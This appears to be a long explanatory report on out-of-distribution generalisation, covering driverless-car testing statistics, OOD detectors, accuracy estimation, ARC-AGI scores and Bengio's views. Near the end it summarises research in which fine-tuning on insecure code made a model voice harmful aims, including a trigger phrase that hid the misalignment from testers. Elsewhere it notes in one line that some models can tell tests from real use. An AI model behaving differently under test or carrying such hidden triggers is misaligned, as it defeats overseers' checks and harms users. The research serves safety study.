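Verification is difficult even when conditions stay the same. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is about e^(−np), which is 5% when np is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p is less than about 3/n

If p were any higher, a run of n trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

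Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would need about

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) = 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one death occurred during the test, the company would need about 435 million miles instead.

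Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence. For a 5% improvement, it would need 215 billion. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on a fixed, exactly known human death rate, and the actual rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

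Less serious events are more common, so measuring them takes fewer miles. Showing the same 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo's 170 million driverless miles by May 2026 exceed both figures, but they are too few to establish whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as the average human driver would have about a 16% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

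Part of the argument is also out of date because fleets have grown. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of. On the same schedule, 4,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about four months, though 11 billion miles would still take 13 years. However, Waymo accumulated its miles largely by carrying passengers, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could show before releasing its cars to the public.

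### After an update or a move

The 3/n rule holds only for trials drawn from Q and run on the system that will be used, and a software update changes that system. Suppose an update alters the car's decisions on only one mile in 1,000, and on those miles the new software causes one death per 100,000 miles. That adds one death per 100 million miles, about as many as human drivers cause in total. The company can replay old recordings to find where the two versions differ, which may let it keep the evidence from the other 999 miles. It still has to test the new decisions, and the old evidence for an unchanged decision applies only if the situations that follow are unchanged too.

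Moving to a new city changes Q. Suppose a fleet completes three million trips without a serious failure, so the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below one in a million. If steep icy hills occurred on one trip in 100,000, the fleet drove on about 30 of them. Thirty successes show that the car fails on fewer than about 10% of such hills. If one trip in 100 in the new city includes such a hill, the same evidence is compatible with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which is a thousand times the original bound. If the old city had no icy hills at all, the three million trips give no bound on the failure rate on such hills.

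Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, which adds a further gap because they may behave differently in the two.

### How a detector scores an input

Developers who cannot test every condition might still build a system that detects an unfamiliar case and stops or requests help. An image classifier usually converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and then converts these into a probability for each class it was trained to recognise. Most detectors use either the probabilities or the features.

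The simplest probability-based detector uses the classifier's largest class probability as its score. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives an image 55% for cat and 45% for dog, the score is 0.55, and a detector that flags scores below 0.7 flags the image. A common feature-based detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between the image's features and the average features of the nearest class. This distance gives less weight to differences along directions where the training images vary a lot.

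*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither score measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. A low probability means the classifier cannot decide between its classes, which also happens with ordinary photos that contain both a cat and a dog. A picture of an aeroplane can get a high probability if it shares the features that separate dogs from cats.

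An unusual input also does not necessarily make the model's answer likely to be wrong. X-rays from a new scanner may look unusual and still be easy to read. After the ban on right turns, the old answer is wrong, but a detector that examines only the camera image cannot flag the problem because the image looks the same as before.

### What detectors miss

Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. A Mahalanobis detector, used to flag unfamiliar images, rated a random dog as more unusual than a random image from the trained classes only about 54% of the time (AUC 0.537), where chance is 50%. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two almost entirely overlapped.

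Larger classifiers did better, but still poorly. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data and set each probability-based detector to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones. In a language test, with a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the detectors accepted over 90% of examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets has the same task with different sentences, so the model may have answered many of its examples correctly, and missing that kind of shift can be harmless.

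Training on examples of unfamiliar things helps a model detect some new objects but not others, and it can reduce accuracy on altered images of familiar ones. Li and colleagues gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines a third class, "other", made up of cups and skyscrapers. It then classified bottles and cans as "other", but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They also trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of outside images. This improved detection of most kinds of new object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects, which the network should still have recognised.

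More ordinary training data can make some detectors of unfamiliar inputs worse. One family of methods measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, for example by checking how much several trained copies disagree. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, even though the unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as they added training data.

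They then tested whether scale would solve the problem, using twelve models of different sizes and kinds of pretraining. The familiar images came from ImageNet and the unfamiliar ones from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's classes. To estimate the best result each model's features allow, they trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two sets apart. No real detector could be trained this way, because its developer would not have the unfamiliar images. Larger models and more pretraining helped, but slowly. With the largest model, pretrained on images from across the internet, even the linear classifier had an AUC below 0.95, and the best real detector did worse.

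A more flexible classifier might separate the two sets better, so Li and colleagues go a little too far in calling the shortfall from a perfect AUC irreducible. The gap between the linear classifier and the real detectors matters more in practice. Much of that gap disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that best separated the two sets, but the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A developer would therefore have to know which kind to expect before choosing the features.

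Detectors that model the familiar images directly, instead of using a classifier's features, also have problems. When Li and colleagues made such a model fit ImageNet's features progressively worse, its detection improved at every step. An image's probability among familiar images isn't enough to determine whether it came from another source, because that also depends on how probable the image is in the other source.

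### When detection is learnable

Theory helps to explain why no detector works everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) gives a necessary condition for detection to be learnable and uses it to prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. For example, if a familiar and an unfamiliar source can both produce the same image, no detector can reliably tell which source it came from. Fang also finds that some assumptions behind the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning detection in some practical settings.

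Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic, since OOD detection works reasonably well in practice. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every problem of a given type, while non-uniform learnability lets the size vary from problem to problem. Several negative results become positive under the second, weaker standard. This is only partly reassuring for a developer, who may not know the facts about the problem that determine how much data is enough. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not yet settled on best practices for detecting shift in complex real-world data.

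### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital may want to know how often its classifier is now wrong, but have only new images without confirmed diagnoses. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the error rate cannot be worked out from such data without assumptions about the shift, even by someone who knows the whole training distribution and the exact distribution of new inputs.

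The shadow in the earlier example appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without. If 10% of patients in the training data have pneumonia, and the classifier diagnoses it whenever it finds the shadow, its error rate in training is 5.5%. At a new hospital, 30% of the X-rays have the shadow.

If the change is label shift, the pneumonia rate must be about 29%, and the classifier's error rate is 6.5%. If it is covariate shift, an X-ray with the shadow still has a 67% chance of pneumonia, as in training, and the error rate is 10.8%. The unlabelled images are the same in both cases, so no method can give the right answer in both. Under concept shift, the error rate could be anything.

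Garg and colleagues nevertheless devised a method that often works for estimating a classifier's error rate on new data. It sets a confidence threshold using labelled data like the training data. If the classifier gets 10% of those cases wrong, the threshold is set so that 10% of them fall below it. If 25% of the new cases fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate is 25%. On a range of image and text datasets, including several from WILDS, the estimates were typically off by between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points, and the method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

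The method did much worse when familiar categories contained new types, such as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds was tested on others. On four datasets of this kind, the average error of its best version ranged from about 7 to 18 points. The method assumes that the classifier becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes, and that assumption is least safe for types missing from its training data.

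A few labels make the problem much easier. With 400 randomly chosen X-rays from the new hospital and a reliable diagnosis for each, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to distinguish 6.5% from 10.8%. But the hospital can collect these labels only after it has images of its own patients.

### Lowering risk without a complete list

A developer can make a system safer without a complete list of conditions. Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. If each of five hazards occurs independently on 1% of trips, all five occur together on one trip in ten billion, but a simulator can produce that trip on demand. The 3/n rule then applies to the simulated trips. It applies to real trips only to the extent that the simulator reproduces how roads, sensors and other drivers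 behave, and a simulator contains only the factors that someone put into it.

Staged release limits the harm from whatever the simulator left out. Suppose the true rate of serious failures in a new city is one in 10,000 trips, and the company takes a week to notice a problem and withdraw its cars. It can expect seven more failures during that week at 10,000 trips a day, but only 0.07 at 100 trips a day. At the smaller scale, however, the first failure takes about 100 days on average to occur, so a month without one is weak evidence of safety.

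Abstention means that a system gives no answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a classifier gets 10% of X-rays wrong, and half its mistakes are among the 10% of images on which it is least confident. If a radiologist reads those images instead, the classifier's error rate on the rest is 5.6%. Even a detector that misses most unfamiliar images can be useful in this way, provided nobody assumes that an image it doesn't flag is familiar.

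Regulators can also revise their requirements as evidence comes in. Kalra and Paddock consider this essential because uncertainty will remain after any amount of testing. Waiting for near-certainty also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars would improve faster and save more lives overall under a less demanding standard, but also that a public backlash after a crash could end the industry.

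Driving examiners license new drivers after a short test that may not include snow or a motorway at night. They can rely on long experience of how other people with similar training cope with such conditions, but there is no comparable population from which to judge a new version of a driving program.

Staged release and monitoring work best when early failures are small and visible. A crash is easy to see, but a bank that wrongly rejects a loan applicant rarely finds out, because it can't observe whether that person would have repaid.

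## Language models on unfamiliar tasks

Large language models pose the strongest challenge to both claims. Their developers train them on much of the public web, and the best models now solve nearly every puzzle in tests that defeated all earlier ones. If those puzzles are unlike anything in the training data, which still has to be established, out-of-distribution generalisation may be closer to solved than the record of hospital classifiers suggests, and the breadth of the training data may be much of the reason.

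### What has the model already seen?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions have leaked onto the web, and a model gets 95% of those right but only 60% of the others. Its overall score of 67% overstates how well it handles new questions. A developer can search the training text for exact copies and delete them, but near-duplicates, such as a translation or the same problem with different names and numbers, are much harder to find.

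Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, because companies don't publish it, so they have to rely on indirect signs of whether a problem was in it. *Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models did worse on hard problems than their scores on easier ones would suggest. One possible reason is that the easier problems were in the training data.

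Another approach is to test a model on something that did not exist when its training data ended. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions a demonstration in which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have memorised a guide to the game, but it may have read a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, so the sequel was not necessarily unfamiliar to it.

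### ARC-AGI, a test of novelty

The researcher François Chollet created ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can solve problems that nobody could prepare it for. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of the first two versions. Each task has a few demonstration pairs, typically three, each made up of an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and produce the output for a new input, with two attempts allowed. For example, each input might contain several shapes, and each output only the shape with a hole in it.

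Every task in the ARC-AGI benchmark has a different rule, and none requires language or knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting. In version 2, at least two members of the public solved each task.

The ARC Prize Foundation released version 2 of its tests in March 2025, when AI systems could solve only a few per cent of it. By November 2025 the best entry in the foundation's competition had reached 24%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% soon afterwards. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

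Those commercial models took a "semi-private" test, which may have leaked because ARC Prize has to send the tasks to the companies' servers. Competition entries are tested on a fully private set. The 2026 winner scored 91.25% on that set using open-source AI and no internet access, according to the team's press release (FinanzNachrichten, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*). Leaked answers are therefore a poor explanation for the progress on version 2.

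ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on finishing the levels and on how many actions the player needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

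Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed.

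| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 2 | Version 3, Standard | Version 3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

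The Standard scores for the last three models come from a short news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain than the others. ARC Prize does not name the harness for Claude Fable 5.2 in its own list, but 97.7% is presumably the model's Provider Adapter score.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7% in eight weeks, is still very large.

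### Wider generalisation or wider training?

Either the models now generalise further, or their training now covers tasks of this kind. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues favoured the second explanation for versions 1 and 2, citing a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives each grid to a model as rows of integers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, Gemini nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers, so its training data must have contained a good deal of ARC material.

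Gemini could have overfitted without seeing the private tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe the public and private tasks as so similar that training on enough public ones prepares a model for the private ones. The private tasks are then new draws from P, and a high score on them is ordinary in-distribution generalisation. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether this subtler overfitting was accidental or deliberate, or how much it had raised scores. The winners of the 2025 competition openly relied on large numbers of synthetic puzzles.

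Comparing versions 2 and 3 also gives some support to this explanation. A general ability to handle novelty should help with both, but ARC Prize lists several models that do well only on version 2. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on version 2 in November 2026 and 2.55% on version 3. A DeepSeek model scored 78.1% on version 2 and 5.8% on version 3. The games in version 3 require exploration and memory as well as finding rules, so the gap doesn't prove that these models had merely learned the puzzle format.

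The best evidence for wider generalisation is how Astra played the games. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median successful player among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they succeeded. In its notes, Astra also devised a shorthand for the mechanics of particular games, such as a sequence of parts to extend and retract. A model that had only stored solutions to similar games would have little use for such notes, and one that relied on blind trial and error would need more moves.

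The hidden games also seem to differ from the published ones, since ARC Prize mentions a competitor who found the public games an unreliable guide to leaderboard scores. But developers had known the general format since March. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company trained Astra on thousands of similar games. Such training might teach a model to explore efficiently, as experience teaches human players.

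The difference between harnesses complicates both explanations. Astra's weights were the same in each harness, so training coverage can't explain why its score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. Some of the low scores on version 3 must therefore reflect lost working memory more than an inability to cope with novelty. OpenAI had made this complaint in July about GPT-5.6 Sol, because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons needed a standard setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

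Some ARC tasks can be solved with hardly any training data. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It searches for the shortest description that accounts for the demonstration pairs and uses it to fill in the missing output. It solved 20% of the version 1 evaluation tasks and 4% of version 2. Since it was trained on no other puzzles, its success came from its inductive bias, a preference for short descriptions.

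The claim that the problem is unsolved concerns systems without data from Q, so the ARC results bear on it only indirectly. An ARC puzzle comes with a few labelled examples of its own rule, and a player in version 3 collects data by trying things out, so both test fast adaptation. That may be more useful than generalising without data from Q wherever a system can experiment easily, but an X-ray classifier can't try out diagnoses on patients and see at once which were right. ARC Prize considers Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world.

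The results also don't establish that data alone was enough, because OpenAI has not published how much of the improvement between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 came from more data and how much from changes in method. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release version 4, with a new format, in early 2027. A high score on the first day, before any developer could train for the new format, would be much better evidence of wide generalisation than a high score six months later.

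### New mathematics

Models cannot have memorised a proof that nobody has found, so open problems avoid the most direct form of contamination. In November 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Faisal also mentions a reported proof by OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an external force.

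The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A successful check would rule out a faulty step, but people have to confirm that the code contains no unproved assumptions and that the statement it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. Neither thezvi nor Faisal describes an independent check of this kind, so the result should count as a strong claim that still needs outside confirmation.

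If the proofs hold up, they would show that a model can produce important results absent from its training data. The individual steps might still be familiar, because a new proof can combine known techniques in a new order, as Kang's video models combined familiar objects. Even so, a combination that mathematicians had failed to find for more than a century would be far more impressive than those the video models produced.

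In mathematics, a system can also fail often and still succeed. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, 50,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including a correct one, and a proof checker can pick it out. A radiology department has no such checker, and it needs most first answers to be right. Chollet and colleagues similarly argue that current systems can reliably automate a task when the training data cover enough of the relevant knowledge and the task provides feedback that a computer can verify.

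### Reasoning beyond the training range

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, tested whether these steps help a model go beyond its training data. They trained small language models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. The models had to transform strings of letters in steps, by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet (CODE becomes PBQR) or by rotating the letters' positions (CODE becomes ODEC).

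The models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on. But after training on three of the four ways to combine two steps, they almost never solved problems that used the fourth. Models trained on strings of one length also failed on shorter and longer strings. Their written steps often read like sound reasoning but led to a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on very few examples of the new kind quickly fixed these failures, again showing how effective data from the new setting can be.

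These results are good evidence that a model can produce fluent reasoning steps without having learned a general method. They are weaker evidence about commercial models, which were trained on thousands of kinds of procedure rather than two. Zhao's models had only three combinations to learn from, and a model with much more varied training might well handle the fourth combination. Kang's video models handled new combinations far better after training on dozens of combinations than after training on a few.

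Samiei and colleagues treat harder problems more generally, calling a problem out of distribution in complexity if even its simplest solution needs more steps, or a richer structure, than the solution to any training example. The length of the question does not matter, since a short logic puzzle may take more steps to solve than a long string of identical letters takes to process. In their example, someone might recognise the Roman numerals V and IV at a glance but has to apply rules to work out LXXXIX.

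Samiei and colleagues argue that more data cannot secure this kind of generalisation, because one can always devise a problem harder than any in the training set. This is true, but the same objection applies to any finite training set and any learner, including a person. The practical questions are whether users bring problems harder than those in the training data, and whether a model trained on problems of many difficulties learns a method that extends to them. Samiei and colleagues offer a framework for studying this, but no test results that would settle it.

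Tests on longer problems can also mislead. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete ten steps without error about 90% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Its accuracy on whole problems falls as they get longer, even though it handles late steps as well as early ones. Researchers have to measure accuracy at each step separately to find out whether it declines.

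Galanti (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse*, describes a test that does this, which he developed with Koplow and Poggio. The model has to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is a product of three bits chosen from twelve, so there are 220 possibilities and a guess is right about 0.45% of the time. At each step, the model receives the terms found so far and a set of new examples. In each example the label is

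y = (combined value of the known terms) ⊕ (value of the next term)

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the known terms give 1 and the label is 0, the next term must be 1, so all three of its bits are 1 in that example. That rules out every choice of three bits that includes a 0, and a few more examples usually leave one choice. A model that ignores the known terms sees labels that look more and more like coin flips as the formula gets longer.

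Small models without tools got worse at finding the next term as the number of known terms grew, until they did little better than guessing. The accuracy of three larger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the leading models in late 2025, started higher and held up for longer, but it also fell. The evidence for the larger models is limited because each answered only a handful of questions for each number of known terms. Newer models may also do better.

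It is also unclear how much of this is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation. The models may have learned the right procedure but make mistakes in carrying out a long calculation, as most people would when multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in their heads.

### Giving the model tools

Galanti's test supports that interpretation, because the same models did much better when they could write code, run it and correct it. Small Qwen models with up to ten rounds of revision stayed accurate with as many as 127 known terms. One of them, with four billion parameters, still failed on long formulas when it had only one attempt at the code. The improvement required neither new training data nor a larger model.

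Similar methods raised scores on ARC. A system from the company Poetiq has a model write a program for each puzzle, run it on the demonstration pairs and fix the errors. Chollet and colleagues found that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on version 2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports the objection that the solver is specific to ARC and may not help with real applications. Poetiq replied that the larger system behind it is meant for general use.

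In May 2026 Wang and colleagues argued that agents are the missing approach to out-of-distribution generalisation. They define an agent narrowly, as a system that diagnoses how an input is unfamiliar, chooses among several responses, can use resources outside the model, and checks the result before it answers. Depending on the diagnosis, it might look up a document, run a calculation, split the problem into parts or ask a person.

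Wang and colleagues' main argument is that a model cannot learn to answer some questions through any practical adjustment of its parameters. No adjustment can supply a fact that appears neither in the training data nor in the inputs available at deployment, and a network cannot reliably learn some exact calculations. A search engine or a calculator can answer such questions. Wang and colleagues admit that their formal result on this point is true by definition, since a system with an extra source of answers can answer at least as many questions as one without it.

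They do not claim that agents make better models unnecessary, and the ARC results suggest that both agents and models matter. A newer model raised OpenAI's score from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same Standard harness, and a better harness then raised it to 99.9%.

One weakness of the proposal is that the agent has to notice that an input is unfamiliar before it can choose a suitable response, and the detectors that Li and colleagues tested often missed unfamiliar images. Wang and colleagues answer that an agent needs only a usable sign that it is handling the input badly. Such a sign is easy to get when a program crashes or a proof fails to check, but not when an X-ray classifier gives a confident wrong diagnosis.

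The outside source also has to contain the answer. A model trained before a city banned right turns cannot recall the ban, but an agent could look it up as soon as the council published it. This is adaptation with information from Q, and it makes rule changes much easier to handle in practice when someone has written them down. It helps less with a new scanner whose effect on the images nobody has studied. Wang and colleagues also concede that agents fail in new ways, for example by retrieving the wrong document and basing several further steps on it.

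### When training spreads too widely

A model's skills and its conduct may not generalise equally well. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is an impression from use, but there is also experimental evidence that a model's conduct can change in settings far from those in its training.

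In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, or gave harmful advice in response to harmless questions. On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or attitudes, compared with almost none of the original model's answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, and the effect varied between models.

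The researchers then trained another copy on similar insecure code, but in these examples the user asked for it for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the earlier misalignment. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered too. "Write insecure code" and "harm the user" both fitted the original examples, just as "get the coin" and "go right" both fitted the CoinRun levels, and the model learned something closer to the broader rule.

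Varied training data usually helps a model generalise, but it can also spread unwanted behaviour. With the length of training held fixed, models that saw 6,000 different examples of the narrow behaviour became more misaligned than models that saw 500 examples repeatedly.

In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model was misaligned when the phrase was present and behaved almost normally otherwise, so a tester who did not know the phrase would probably have judged it safe.

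## What Bengio and other researchers say about the problem

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has argued since at least 2019 that larger datasets alone will not make machines as flexible as people. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks. He comes close to claiming both that the problem is central and that data alone cannot solve it. But he gives the problem more weight in some texts than in others, and he often means something broader by it than performing well without data from Q.

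### How strongly he put it

In *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Bengio (2019) asked whether bigger datasets, models and computers would be enough for human-level AI. He listed three things that deep learning still lacked: out-of-distribution generalisation and transfer to new tasks; higher-level cognition, including an understanding of causes; and the perspective of an agent that acts in the world and seeks knowledge. He presented the three as connected and did not call out-of-distribution generalisation the most important.

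Bengio thought agents in particular would need out-of-distribution generalisation, because an agent's own actions change what it observes. For example, a robot that opens a door starts to receive images of a different room. Other agents, new sensors and the passing of time also change the data. Shuffling the examples before training makes them look i.i.d. but only hides these changes. He concluded that researchers need a new assumption to replace the i.i.d. one, since a learner with no assumptions has no basis for generalising.

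Goyal and Bengio (2020) state the view at greater length in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*. They call larger, more varied datasets and more computing "important but insufficient" without further inductive biases. Their paper comes closest to making out-of-distribution generalisation the central problem, since the extra biases are meant to extend good results on familiar data to new distributions and tasks. Their goal allows for a few examples from the new setting, however, so it covers adaptation as well as generalisation.

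The most quoted version is *Deep Learning for AI*, the lecture that the three prizewinners, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, published together in 2021. They expected scaling to improve existing systems a lot, but thought that some basic deficiencies "cannot be overcome by scaling alone". They named three: current systems need too many labels or trials, cope with changes in distribution less well than people, and are weak at tasks that take a deliberate sequence of steps. They also called the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic and observed that the best systems tend to do worse outside the laboratory.

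Robustness to shift is second on that list, which is again unranked. The lecture then treats it as a special case of a more general aim, learning a new task from fewer examples. On that account, the deeper problem is how much data the systems need, and distribution shift is one of the situations where that problem appears.

Language models had improved a great deal by 2023, when Bengio and his student Edward Hu wrote the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They grant that scaling seems to work really well, but object that large models still make factual errors and behave unpredictably in use. They judge that further scaling is "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". Their forecast is about reliability in general, and failures under distribution shift are only part of that.

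In their post, Bengio and Hu pointed to the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. This evidence is weaker than it seems. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already tested still larger models on eleven of these tasks and found that performance kept getting worse on only four. On six, it fell and then recovered as the models grew.

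### Local changes and reusable knowledge

Bengio replaces the i.i.d. assumption with the assumption that most changes in distribution are local. An intervention affects one or a few causes, and every other mechanism stays the same. If a model stores its knowledge in pieces that match the real mechanisms, it has to revise only the pieces whose mechanisms changed.

The earlier example of the shadow on the X-ray, in which the pneumonia rate rises from 0.1% in August to 5% in January, shows how this would work. A model that follows the causal direction, from disease to shadow, stores three numbers:

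P(pneumonia), P(shadow | pneumonia), P(shadow | no pneumonia)

Only the first has changed. A model that works in the opposite direction stores

P(shadow), P(pneumonia | shadow), P(pneumonia | no shadow)

and all three are now wrong. The first has gone from about 5% to 9%, the second from 2% to 49%, and the third from 0.01% to 0.6%. With ten such findings instead of one, each depending only on the disease, the causal model has 21 numbers and still needs to revise only one. A table that gives the chance of pneumonia for each combination of findings has 1,024 entries, and a change in the disease rate alters all of them.

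Someone who knew that only the disease rate had changed could correct the whole table with a single adjustment to the odds, as Lipton's method does. The hard part is knowing that only the rate has changed, and that knowledge is built into the causal model.

In the 2019 talk, Bengio also used this reasoning to infer which variable causes the other. Two models, one for each causal direction, can fit the August data equally well, so more August data would never separate them. After the change, the model with the right direction needs fewer new examples to recover. Speed of recovery is therefore evidence of causal direction, and a developer can use it as a training signal. This requires data from at least two distributions, which is one reason Goyal and Bengio want training environments that change over time instead of large fixed datasets.

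Bengio and Hu contrast two equations to explain why causal knowledge should carry over to new settings. Einstein's E = mc² should hold whatever else happens in the world. An equation in which a country's output grows by 5% a year, plus noise, may fit decades of records but fail after a change of policy. A causal model also predicts the effects of actions nobody has yet taken. They describe such a model as a very large family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, so learning it once gives predictions for many settings absent from the data.

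The last part of the mechanism is deliberate reasoning. Bengio borrows psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the fast, intuitive System 1 and the slow, step-by-step System 2. He compares the deep learning of 2019 to System 1. When using System 2, a person holds a few concepts in mind at once and can combine them in ways they have never experienced. His example is someone trapped in a car who breaks the window with a headrest. The situation may have had zero probability given the person's past experience, but headrests, glass and hard objects were all familiar.

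### How far the remedy has got

The local-change assumption fits some of the failures in earlier sections better than others. A new make of scanner is a local change, provided the model represents the scanner separately from the patient. COVID-19 changed several things at once in the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model, so even a model with separate parts would have needed changes to many of them.

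A model also has to extract variables such as "scanner" and "lung" from an X-ray's raw pixels before any change can look local. Goyal and Bengio report much progress on representing objects but say that much more is needed on the other biases they propose, such as treating shifts as interventions and keeping the links between variables sparse. How to combine the biases efficiently in one system was mostly an open question. Bengio's 2019 slides reported better out-of-distribution results for an early design, a network of small modules that interact sparsely. But IRM, which rests on a related causal idea, was no better than ordinary training on DomainBed, so there is still little evidence that the approach works on realistic shifts.

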